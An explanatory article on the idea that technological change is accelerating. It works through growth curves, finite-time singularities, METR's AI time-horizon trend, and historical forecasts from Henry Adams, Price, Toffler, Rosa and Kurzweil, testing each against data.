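# Accelerating technological change: how it has been described, forecast and told apart from recursive self-improvement

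## What does it mean to say that technological change is accelerating?

Accelerating technological change is the idea that technology improves faster and faster. Writers have proposed versions of it for more than a century, and it now appears in research on economic growth, forecasts of computing and arguments about artificial intelligence (AI). Some versions only describe the past, such as the claim that major inventions have come at shorter and shorter intervals. Others are forecasts, and the boldest extend a rising curve to a date when human affairs would change beyond recognition, an event many writers call the singularity.

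Much of the disagreement starts with the word "accelerating", which can mean either that a technology gains more each year than the last or, more strongly, that its percentage growth rate is rising. A technology that starts at 100 and improves by 10% a year gains 10 points in the first year, 11 in the second and about 98 in the twenty-fifth. Someone living through the period would probably feel that things were speeding up, although the growth rate stayed at 10%. Under the stronger claim, the rate itself rises, say from 10% to 12% to 15%, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. A chart that curves upward on an ordinary scale does not establish the stronger claim, because constant percentage growth also produces that curve. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, constant percentage growth appears as a straight line, while a rising percentage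 rate bends the line upward.

### Four growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period. An example is x = 100 + 10t, where t is the number of years.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
| Growth rate at that date | 10% | 5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 2% |

Because the yearly gain never changes while the total grows, the percentage rate keeps falling.

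Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. For example, if x = 100 × 2^(t/10) and t is in years, x doubles every ten years.

| Year | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Growth rate at that date | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Michael Kremer's 1993 model of population and ideas, for example, produces this kind of growth. The simplest formula is x = 1/(T − t), and the table uses T = 100.

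| Year | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | 93.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Growth rate at that date | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% |
| Years to the next doubling | 50 | 25 | 12.5 | 6.25 | 3.125 |

By year 99 x has reached 1, by year 99.99 it has reached 100, and at year 100 the formula divides by zero. Year 100 is the curve's finite-time singularity, the date when a hyperbolic curve reaches infinity on paper and by which the model must therefore fail. The growth rate of a true hyperbola climbs smoothly the whole way, so no separate event sets off the rise, and as *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) points out, no calculation can date a switch from slow growth to fast. People are tempted to look for a trigger because, on an ordinary chart, the curve looks flat for most of the century and then nearly vertical.

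All three curves come from one equation, which Ord (2026) writes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* as rate of change = k × x^r. The exponent r measures how strongly the present level of x feeds back into its own growth. With r = 0 there is no feedback and growth is linear. With r = 1 growth is exponential, and any r above 1 gives a hyperbola (the table above has r = 2). Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses the step from r = 1 to r = 2 to represent the moment when AI takes over AI design from human engineers.

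Infinitely many doublings can fit in before a fixed date if each takes half as long as the last. Ord retells a toy model of this that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Computers first double in speed in two years. If AI systems running on those computers do the research, they now work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years. This result depends on the intervals shrinking towards zero. If each round of improvement needs some minimum time, however short, growth can still be extremely fast, but it has no singularity.

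A rising percentage growth rate is therefore not enough to show that growth is hyperbolic and that the quantity would become infinite at a finite date. Ord gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. This is faster than exponential growth, but if the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, the quantity stays finite at every date.

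Ord doubts that anyone working on models whose fitted curves contain a singularity expects the quantity to become infinite. The usual view is that something the model leaves out takes over before that date, though opinions differ on what. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) reports one reading in which the singularity merely shows that the growth cannot last in a finite system, and another, common among writers of "Big History", in which it marks a coming transition. It also warns that fits over very long periods leave the date highly uncertain, and that some apparent successes are coincidences. For example, one model placed a singularity in output per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008. At best, a fitted date is a time by which the present pattern must have ended, and the curve can't be used to predict what follows.

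### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The fourth curve, logistic growth (the S-curve), is the one that most often describes a single technology or a spreading disease. It looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. If it starts at 100 and initially doubles in about ten years, its formula is x = L/(1 + (L/100 − 1) × 2^(−t/10)), where L is the ceiling. The table compares two logistic curves with an exponential.

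| Year | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100,000 | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 388 | 399 | 400 |
| 40 | 1,391 | 1,576 | 1,600 |
| 60 | 3,926 | 6,021 | 6,400 |
| 80 | 7,211 | 20,398 | 25,600 |
| 100 | 9,118 | 50,618 | 102,400 |

After twenty years, when the quantity has doubled twice, the lowest curve is 3% below the highest. Ordinary measurement error would hide that gap, even though the curves differ by a factor of eleven at year 100. Over a shorter period, even a straight line would be hard to distinguish from any of them.

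*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why forecasters cannot work out the ceiling of an S-curve from early data, even with better statistics. A logistic curve grows at the exponential rate multiplied by a damping factor, 1 − x/L, where x is the current level and L is the ceiling. While x is small compared with L, that factor is almost exactly 1, so early observations determine the growth rate but give almost no information about L. Real processes can be even harder to forecast. The paper constructs a family of S-curves in which damping begins only at half the ceiling. Below that level the curves are exactly exponential, so even infinitely many perfect measurements there could not distinguish a low ceiling from a high one.

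Forecasts made by fitting S-curves to unfinished data tend to be too low. The fits tend to place the turning point, where growth begins to slow, close to the present, and the ceiling at around twice the current level. *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts how the demographer Raymond Pearl fitted a logistic curve to the US censuses of 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could never exceed 197 million, which it did long ago. A July 2020 paper cited by Sandberg and colleagues forecast a total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections worldwide. By the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, a little over a year later, the count was at least ten times that.

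The same problem has come up in AI. METR, a research non-profit, gives each leading AI model a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In 2025 METR reported that horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to 15 of the models and put the turning point at 6 June 2025. They said that data alone could not rule out either an exponential or a logistic curve, and that they aimed to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were. Their caution was warranted because their newest model dated from November 2025, so the fit had put the turning point just before the end of the data, where such fits usually put it.

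Two further details weaken the comparison. A logistic curve has one more adjustable parameter than an exponential. Ge and colleagues also minimised errors in the horizon itself, which gives the long recent horizons most of the weight, whereas METR had minimised errors in its logarithm. The series did not level off soon afterwards, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) still describes an exponential increase in METR's chart, which METR maintained until May 2026. The series may still level off later.

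Ge and colleagues also suggest why an exponential might be an illusion. They multiply several logistic curves, each representing a separate technology with its own turning point, and prove that the product keeps rising until the last curve has passed its turning point. A series of breakthroughs can therefore look like one smooth trend, but the trend continues only as long as the breakthroughs do.

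### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

So far x has been abstract. In practice someone has to choose what to count, and that choice alone can determine whether technological change appears to be accelerating.

The same progress can be correctly described as linear or exponential, depending on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the measure researchers usually use. But Elo is the logarithm of a more basic number, a player's strength, defined so that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of one beating the other. Ord notes that the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have therefore grown exponentially. Similarly, if the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, the count grows exponentially while the number of doublings grows linearly.

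A change of measure can even create a singularity. Take a machine whose error rate falls by two percentage points a year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 tasks | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Average tasks per error | 10 | 12.5 | 16.7 | 25 | 50 | infinite |

The upper row is a straight line and the lower row is a hyperbola with a singularity at year 5, but the singularity means only that the machine stops making mistakes. This is a worked version of one of Ord's examples. Similarly, if a price falls by a fixed number of dollars each year, the amount that a dollar buys follows a hyperbola.

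Patent counts and output per person are other common measures, and each has limitations. If a patent office grants the same number of patents every year, the annual count is flat while the total stock grows, by a smaller percentage each year. Neither series measures how useful the patents are. Output per person averages over everything an economy makes, so it can grow by a few per cent a year while computer performance grows by a steady 59% a year, doubling every 18 months. Results also differ among measures of technology alone. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* finds that many indicators of innovation look exponential in the short term, but that the speed of transmitting information has grown much faster than exponentially over two centuries.

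Test scores have the opposite defect. They cannot exceed 100%, so a score that keeps improving must eventually flatten, even if the underlying ability does not. Ge and colleagues say this is why METR devised a measure without an upper limit, the time horizon. Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem with that measure when they reanalysed the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 software tasks. They estimated how hard each task was for the models and compared that with how long it took people. Difficulty generally rose with human time, but it hardly rose at all between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and take up equal space on METR's chart. One alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many tests into a single score. It is broader, but its points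 are harder to picture than an hour of work.

Taking logarithms can turn faster-than-exponential growth into ordinary exponential growth, so a claim of acceleration in the strong sense depends on the argument for using a particular scale. But Ord shows that taking logarithms does not remove a finite-time singularity, because the logarithm of a quantity that becomes infinite becomes infinite on the same date. The singularity disappears only under a measure with a ceiling, such as the error rate above. Ord considers the time horizon close to that example, because an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task that METR tests, but the model might still lack creativity or the ability to go on learning.

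### Four terms

A finite-time singularity is a property of an equation, while the technological singularity is a supposed event. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) points out that many who expect the event argue only for exponential growth, which has no finite-time singularity. The terms below also have distinct meanings.

- Broad acceleration is a rise in the rate of technological change across many fields, whatever its cause. More researchers, better instruments or a widely useful invention could each bring it about.
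- Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems carry out the next round of improvement. Ord uses the term inclusively, so that it covers cases in which people still do most of the work and cases in which the gains soon fizzle out.
- The intelligence explosion is the hypothesis, which the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965, that recursive self-improvement would quickly produce machines far more intelligent than people. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines.
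- The technological singularity is a disputed term for a future break in history caused by technology; *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) cites a count of nine overlapping theories of it. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reduces the idea to acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence (intelligence far beyond the human level), and writers differ over which of these they mean.

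## Who first described their own age as one of accelerating change?

The idea has no clear first author. Histories often begin with the American historian Henry Adams (1838–1918) because he gave the acceleration a number and a date. Adams credited two earlier French thinkers, Turgot and Auguste Comte, who had divided history into stages of progress. He also recalled that scientists in the 1850s already thought the pace was too fast to last. By 1910 the claim was common enough that the architect Daniel Burnham told a town planning conference in London that the pace of development had "immensely accelerated".

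### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal power

In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his memoir dated 1904, Adams used coal to measure progress. He wrote that the useful power obtained from the world's coal output had doubled roughly every ten years between 1840 and 1900. This figure reflected both the growth in tonnage and his estimate that engines had become three to four times better at turning coal into power over those sixty years.

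Modern estimates make it possible to check his claim. The Encyclopédie de l'énergie, an online reference work, gives world energy consumption in millions of tonnes of oil equivalent, a unit used to compare different fuels.

| Year | 1840 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28 | 82 | 207 | 480 | 731 | 712 | 816 |
| Oil | – | – | 3 | 25 | 53 | 91 | 207 |

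Coal use rose 17-fold from 1840 to 1900, doubling about every 15 years. If engines also became three or four times as efficient, useful power rose between 51-fold and 69-fold. Six doublings in sixty years would be a 64-fold rise, so Adams was about right if his rough figure for efficiency is correct.

His second piece of evidence is weaker. An ocean steamer of 1905 had 30,000 horsepower. He halved that figure for every ten years back to 1835 and got 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. But he named no ship of 1835 to check this against, so he was assuming the rate of doubling he meant to show.

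A steady ten-year doubling is only exponential growth, at about 7% a year. Adams reached the stronger claim by adding earlier centuries, for which he had no figures. He suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years for the eighteenth century, saying that "theory may assume what it likes" until the experts agreed. He then proposed a "formula of squares", in which each century's force is the square of the previous century's. Under this formula, 10 becomes 100 and then 10,000, which is much faster than exponential growth. Adams said he had picked it for its simplicity and other formulas would do as well.

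From the rate of progress since 1800, Henry Adams concluded that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. But he also wrote, in the last chapter of his memoir, that thirty years would be enough to confirm or disprove his theory if it came anywhere near a measurement.

If useful power had doubled every ten years from 1900, it would have grown eightfold by 1930, but coal use grew only 1.7-fold, and coal and oil together about twofold. Efficiency would have had to quadruple in those thirty years to make up the difference, at least as large a gain as Adams thought it had made in the previous sixty. The First World War interrupted the series, but a war should not have broken a law that Adams had called "definite and constant as any law of mechanics".

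The political economist Helen Thompson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, points out that Adams overlooked oil, which was replacing coal in naval ships as he wrote, and the source of electricity. He saw the dynamo, or electrical generator, as an entirely new force, although his friend the physicist Samuel Langley had explained to him that it only carried the heat of coal from one place to another. Coal remained the main source of American electricity for the first half of the twentieth century, so anyone who adds electricity to coal as a separate force counts much of the same energy twice.

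### The square-root rule that ended in 1921

Adams made a bolder attempt in an essay dated 1 January 1909, "The Rule of Phase Applied to History". He fell ill before he could publish it, and his brother Brooks included it in Adams's posthumous book *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). The title refers to work by the physicist Willard Gibbs on when a substance exists as a solid, a liquid or a gas. Adams treated human thought as a substance that passes through its own phases, each beginning when thought changes direction.

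He was surest of the change around 1600, when Galileo, Bacon and Descartes turned from religious to mechanical explanations. He dated the resulting Mechanical Phase from 1600 to 1900. He assumed that the average speed of thought in each phase was the square of its speed in the phase before, and therefore made the length of each phase, in years, the square root of the length of the one before.

| Phase | Calculation | Length in years | End |
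|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 300 × 300 | 90,000 | 1600 |
| Mechanical | assumed | 300 | 1900 |
| Electric | √300 | about 17.5 | 1917 |
| Ethereal | √17.5 | about 4 | 1921 |

The last phase is named after the ether, the medium that physicists then thought carried light. In that phase people would think in pure mathematics and metaphysics, and thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

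Adams saw that his result depended on when the Mechanical Phase ended. If it lasted another hundred years, to 2000, the next two phases would last 20 years and about 4½ years, and the end would come around 2025. He called the difference to the last term negligible. The length of the final phase hardly changes, but its date moves by more than a century.

A worse defect in the rule is that the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is also 3,600 months or 3 centuries, and the rule gives a different forecast for each.

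| Unit used | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | Limit of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 5 years | 8 months | 1905 |
| Years | 17 years | 4 years | 1921 |
| Decades | 55 years | 23 years | 1978 |
| Centuries | 173 years | 132 years | 2204 |

If the calculation is done in months instead of years, thought reaches its limit before Adams wrote the essay. He gives no reason to prefer years to other units, so the date of 1921 is largely the result of an arbitrary choice of unit.

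The rule also does not lead to a finite-time singularity, because repeated square roots shrink its intervals towards one year, whereas those in Solomonoff's model shrink towards zero. From the Ethereal Phase onwards, the series runs 4.2, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.2 years, and then continues indefinitely at about a year per phase. Adams's timeline ends in 1921 only because he had decided that the Ethereal Phase was the last.

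Adams justified such steep curves by claiming that society's movement, by any standard known to science, was a thousand times greater in 1900 than in 1800. The figures in the Encyclopédie de l'énergie do not support this. Use of coal, the energy source Adams chose, started from almost nothing and grew 69-fold over the century. Engines would have had to become about fifteen times as efficient to bring the increase to a thousandfold. Total energy use, most of which came from wood and other plant matter in 1800, grew less than fourfold.

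It is hard to say how seriously he meant this. He described the exercise as guessing "for the amusement of guessing" and left physicists to try other values if his failed. He also allowed for opposite outcomes, either a long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces, so almost any future could have fit his forecast.

Historians have mostly dismissed Henry Adams's physics. Burich (1987) recounts in *Henry Adams, the Second Law of Thermodynamics, and the Course of History* that William Jordy, in his standard study of 1952, accused Adams of distortion, simplification and plain ignorance of science. Jordy mainly criticised a companion work of 1910, in which Adams inferred the decline of civilisation from the second law of thermodynamics (that usable energy constantly drains away). This fits Adams's theory of acceleration, since a society that uses energy ever faster also exhausts it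 sooner. A few historians have read Adams as a satirist who pushed the determinism of his day to absurdity. Physicists were finding that the second law rests on chance, and Burich suggests that Adams, who had read widely in the subject, may have chosen it as a riddle to confound his colleagues.

### Fuller and Price look for something to count

The American designer Buckminster Fuller took up the efficiency part of Adams's calculation. In *Nine Chains to the Moon* (1938) he introduced the word "ephemeralization" for the tendency of technology to do more and more with less and less material, energy and time. Adams's ton of coal, which came to yield three or four times as much power as it once had, is an example.

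Fuller had named a trend without explaining why it should continue. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* supplies a mechanism. In any competition, whoever gets more from the same resources tends to win, and rivals have to copy the method or drop out. Greater efficiency also makes research cheaper and frees people to do it, which brings the next improvement sooner.

The paper's best example is communication. A letter of 10,000 characters that took a month to deliver on horseback carried information at about 0.03 bits per second. The telegraph carried about 3 bits per second, the first links between computers in the 1960s about 300, and fibre-optic cables billions.

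Passenger travel, one of the paper's examples, has not kept accelerating. Magellan's expedition needed more than two years to sail round the world, Jules Verne's hero took 80 days, and an aeroplane of 1945 could do it in two weeks. The paper says "present-day supersonic planes" can do it in less than a day. But Concorde, the last supersonic airliner, had stopped flying in 2003, four years before the paper's date, and its record for the circuit was over 31 hours. Passenger travel has become slower since then, so the same pressure to do more with less has not kept every technology accelerating.

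Efficiency is also a poor guide to total consumption. Between 1840 and 1900, engines came to need much less coal for the same work, but world coal consumption rose 17-fold because people found more uses for cheaper power.

Fuller later tried to measure knowledge. In *Critical Path* (1981) he took everything that humanity knew in the year 1 as one unit and estimated that this stock doubled by about 1500, again by 1750 and again by 1900. The intervals shorten from 1,500 years to 250 and then 150, which would be acceleration in the strong sense. However, the dates are Fuller's judgement, because there is no agreed way to count what humanity knew in the year 1. His earlier chart of the dates when chemists discovered the elements (1946) was based on events that others could check.

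Derek de Solla Price was a British-born physicist who became a historian of science. In *Science Since Babylon* (1961) and *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), he compiled figures for scientific journals, papers and scientists going back as far as the 1660s. Many of the series doubled about every 15 years, or grew tenfold every 50. Science had therefore grown exponentially, at a fairly steady percentage rate, for three centuries.

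Price used exponential growth to explain why 80 to 90% of all the scientists who had ever lived were alive at the time. If the number of people who have ever become scientists doubles every 15 years, and each lives for another 45 years after starting work, then the total 45 years ago was an eighth of what it is now. The other seven-eighths, or 88%, are still living. The calculation gives the same answer at any date on the curve, so a natural philosopher in 1750 could also have said truthfully that most of the scientists who had ever lived were still alive.

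Price also insisted that the growth had to stop. The number of scientists was growing faster than the population, and after two more tenfold increases there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. He concluded that growth would reach its limit in less than a century. He expected it to follow a logistic curve and thought science had probably passed the midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

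Price was roughly right about research spending, at least for the United States. The share of national income spent on research and development had been rising fast, but it levelled off in the mid-1960s and stayed between about 2% and 3% for the next half-century. His forecast for papers was too early. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz analysed several publication databases in 2021 and found long-run growth of about 4% a year, a doubling every 17 years, with no general levelling off. Price had placed the turning point just before the end of his data, as forecasters who expect a logistic curve often do.

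Price estimated that the number of scientists rises roughly as the square of the number of good ones. If so, a fourfold increase in scientists only doubles the number of good ones, and first-rate science doubles every 30 years rather than every 15. Counts of papers may therefore overstate how fast knowledge grows.

### Von Neumann's remark and Toffler's *Future Shock*

The word "singularity" entered the discussion in May 1958, when the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* published Stanislaw Ulam's tribute to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died in 1957. Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it made to human life, but gave no measurements of either. He wrote that together they seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar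 form.

That is one sentence, written from memory about an undated conversation, and it does not make clear which of the two men chose the word. It contains no date or growth rate, and it does not mention machines that design better machines, which I. J. Good wrote about in 1965. Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil later attached their own arguments to the term.

In mathematics, "essential singularity" is a technical term for something different from the finite-time singularity of a hyperbola. Near an essential singularity, a function of a complex variable takes almost every possible value infinitely often, however close one looks. If the two mathematicians intended that sense, they were picturing an unpredictable future rather than infinitely fast progress. They may equally have been using the term loosely.

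Von Neumann's own essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in *Fortune* in 1955, is a better guide to his views. He thought that technology was accelerating, but that the danger came from the Earth's limited size. Earlier industries could spread over larger territories as they grew more powerful. Nuclear weapons, and the control of climate that he expected, would affect the whole planet at once, and no larger territory remained. Steady growth would also lead to this crisis, even without a singularity in any growth curve.

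Adams had already wondered whether people could keep up. He thought the average mind had "succumbed" to the complexity of science by 1850 and that the next generation would need a new kind of social mind. The American writer Alvin Toffler made people's ability to keep up the main issue in *Future Shock* (1970), a bestseller whose title he had coined in an article five years earlier. By future shock he meant the stress and disorientation people suffer from "too much change in too short a time".

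To convey the speed of change, Toffler divided the last 50,000 years into roughly 800 lifetimes of about 62 years each. People spent some 650 of them in caves. Only the last 70 or so had writing, the last six had printed books in large numbers, and the last two had the electric motor. Like other timelines of great inventions, this one depends on what its compiler thinks important, and recent inventions are easier to remember.

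Separately from the timeline, Toffler argued that everyone has an "adaptive range", below which life is too dull and above which the body and mind begin to fail. He thought modern life pushed people over the upper limit in three ways. Their ties to things, places, colleagues and ideas didn't last as long (he called this transience), more of what they met was unfamiliar, and they had more options.

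For evidence, Toffler relied on the psychiatrists Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe, who had given points to events such as a marriage, a bereavement or a new job. People with high totals fell ill more often in the following months. But in Rahe's study of some 2,500 sailors on US Navy cruisers, published in 1970, the correlation between points and later illness was only about 0.12, so life changes accounted for less than 2% of the variation in illness. Such upheavals have also always happened. To show that technology was making people ill, Toffler would have needed evidence that they were becoming more common and that technology was the cause.

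### Rosa's three kinds of acceleration

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa has argued that writers on this subject treat different processes as one. In *Social Acceleration* (2005, English translation 2013), he distinguishes three such processes.

- **Technical acceleration** is the deliberate speeding up of transport, communication and production. Researchers can measure it directly, in kilometres per hour or bits per second.
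- **Acceleration of social change** means that jobs, family arrangements, fashions and habits last for less time. Rosa's test is how long past experience remains a reliable guide to what to expect. In his example, sons once inherited their fathers' trades, later generations each chose one for life, and people now change occupation several times.
- **Acceleration of the pace of life** means that people do or experience more in a given time, by hurrying, taking fewer breaks or doing several things at once.

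Fuller's "more with less" and the figures for telegraphs and cables are mainly about technical acceleration. Toffler's transience is an acceleration of social change, while the overload he feared has more to do with the pace of life. Ulam's sentence covers both technology and "the mode of human life" without separating them. Adams's figures for coal and Price's for journals do not quite fit any of these three kinds of acceleration, because they measure how much people produced rather than how quickly anything happened. The number of papers published each year may double, for example, only because twice as many people are writing them.

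Evidence for one kind of acceleration is not necessarily evidence for another. Technical acceleration should, if anything, slow the pace of life, because faster tools save time. Rosa argues that life speeds up anyway because people do more with the tools. If writing a message takes half as long as it used to but someone writes three times as many, they spend 50% more time on messages. People run short of time whenever the number of tasks grows faster than the speed of doing them. Rosa thinks the three kinds then drive one another, because people who are short of time want faster technology, the technology changes how they work and live, and they have to hurry to keep up.

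The pace of life is the hardest of the three to measure, and surveys of it don't match people's own impressions. John Robinson and Geoffrey Godbey studied diaries in which Americans recorded their days and found that free time rose by about five hours a week between 1965 and 1985. Over much the same period, the share of Americans who said they always felt rushed also rose.

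## What is Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, and does the argument for it hold?

Price expected the growth of science to level off along an S-curve. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed that individual technologies level off, but argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that technological progress as a whole keeps speeding up because a new S-curve begins where the old one flattens. He expanded the argument in his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

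### The argument in five steps

1. Technology supplies the tools for making the next technology. Engineers use today's computers, for example, to design better ones.
2. Each particular method follows an S-curve. Shrinking the transistors on a flat chip works very well for a few decades and then reaches a limit.
3. When one method stalls, a new one takes over.
4. Technology as a whole therefore grows exponentially, although no single method does.
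5. The growth rate itself also rises, because a technology that becomes more useful attracts more money for its development. Kurzweil calls this "double exponential" growth.

Kurzweil thinks technology continues biological evolution and follows the same law. Step 5 is the only step in which he claims acceleration in the strong sense of a rising percentage rate. Even double exponential growth does not reach infinity in finite time, as Kurzweil accepts. *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of his 2005 book, describes the Singularity as a period of change so fast that it seems to rupture history, although growth rates remain finite.

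### How one century could hold 20,000 years of progress

Kurzweil's best-known claim is that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every ten years. This gives about 20,000 years if each whole decade is counted at the rate reached at its end.

| Decade | Rate at its end (2000 = 1) | Years of progress at that rate | Years of progress if the rate rises smoothly |
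|---|---|---|---|
| 2000s | 2 | 20 | 14 |
| 2010s | 4 | 40 | 29 |
| 2020s | 8 | 80 | 58 |
| 2030s to 2080s | 16 to 512 | 10,080 | 7,271 |
| 2090s | 1,024 | 10,240 | 7,387 |
| Whole century | | 20,460 | 14,759 |

The same shortcut reproduces Kurzweil's claim that the next hundred years' worth of progress would take only 25 years. If the rate rises smoothly, that progress takes 30 years. His claim that this century will bring roughly a thousand times as much progress as the last follows from either method, because ten doublings multiply any quantity by 1,024.

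The doubling time affects the total far more than the shortcut does. If the rate of progress doubles every twenty years instead of every ten, the smooth total falls from about 14,800 years to about 900. With ten-year doubling, half of the century's progress comes in the 2090s, the decade furthest from any evidence. There is no agreed unit for a "year of progress" in technology as a whole, so nobody can check the ten-year doubling directly.

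Steps 1 to 4 are enough to produce this large figure, because ordinary exponential growth at 7% a year doubles the yearly gain every ten years.

The book also says that twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years from 2000, and the next twenty years' worth only seven. In *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, the historian Michael Bess takes this sequence literally and argues that it becomes absurd if it continues. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. But a rate that doubles every decade doesn't have that effect. It gives intervals of about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years, which shrink more and more slowly and have no finite total.

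### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil bases his dates on an estimate of the brain's computing power. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. He then extends a curve of how much computing $1,000 buys. In the 2001 essay, he projects that it will buy the equivalent of one human brain in about 2023 and of all human brains together in about 2049.

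Hardware alone would not be intelligent, so in the book Kurzweil also allowed time for developing software, which he expected to come largely from scanning the brain and modelling its regions. He predicted good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and computers that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, with 2029 as his usual date. To pass the test, a machine has to converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person.

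The second date is 2045, when Kurzweil expects a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability", as quoted in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005). He calculated that in the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as all human brains together. A world spending a trillion dollars a year on computing would then add a billion times that much every year. The date depends on how much machine intelligence he chose to count as a transformation. On the essay's curve, a threshold of a million times the capacity of all human brains, instead of a billion, would have made the date about seven years earlier.

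A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity would move the 2023 date by only about three years, because the curve is so steep. An error in the growth rate would matter much more. On the curve, $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second in 2000, which is 23 doublings short of the brain's estimated capacity. At one doubling a year, a $1,000 computer reaches that capacity in 2023, but at one every two years it takes until 2046.

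In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept his forecast dates of 2029 and 2045. He also kept the law, although he now states it mainly for information technologies.

### Do better tools guarantee exponential growth?

Few people would dispute step 1, but feedback from one technology to the next does not by itself determine the shape of the curve. Kurzweil's model assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Knowledge therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, which makes the growth exponential and corresponds to r = 1 in the equation that Ord uses.

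Suppose instead that discoveries get harder, so that the yearly gain in knowledge is proportional only to the square root of computing power. Better computers would still help engineers design better computers, but knowledge would grow roughly as the square of time, and its percentage growth rate would fall every year. Kurzweil calls his own assumption conservative, because separate improvements in chips multiply one another's effects. His assumption may fairly describe computing in the twentieth century, but only data can establish that, since step 1 is equally true when growth slows.

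For step 5 Kurzweil adds spending on computers, N, which he assumes grows exponentially. Knowledge W then follows

rate of change of W = c × N × W,

where c is a constant, so the percentage growth rate of W rises in step with spending. (The solution printed in the essay is wrong. It simplifies to an exponential of t², whose growth rate rises only in a straight line. The curve he fits to the data is a true double exponential, so the slip doesn't affect his dates.)

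Spending did grow, as computing went from a handful of projects in the 1940s to an industry with revenues of over a trillion dollars a year by 2005. But an industry cannot grow faster than the economy forever, just as Price's scientists could not keep growing faster than the population. When computing's share of the economy stops rising, most of the extra push from rising spending disappears, and the growth rate levels off even if steps 1 to 4 still hold.

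### Does a new method always arrive in time?

Kurzweil's best evidence for steps 2 and 3 is a chart of 49 calculating machines, from those used in the 1890 US census to the personal computers of about 2000. It plots how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy. Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, covers only the last part of the chart. Engineers had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, then vacuum tubes, then separate transistors, and performance kept improving through every change.

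Kurzweil's line bends upward on a logarithmic scale. Performance for a given price doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus instead found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. A single jump to a faster rate, which might never happen again, would support step 5 much less than a steadily rising rate would.

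Kurzweil explains that the yearly doubling of the 1990s came from chips holding twice as many transistors, and circuits running twice as fast, every two years. The rapid gains in speed ended at almost exactly the time his book came out. Intel's fastest desktop processors ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004 and at only about 6 gigahertz twenty years later. Computing continued to get cheaper because designers turned to chips that do many calculations at once. But clock speed, which has its own exponential chart in the book, had stalled, and no new technology restored its exponential growth.

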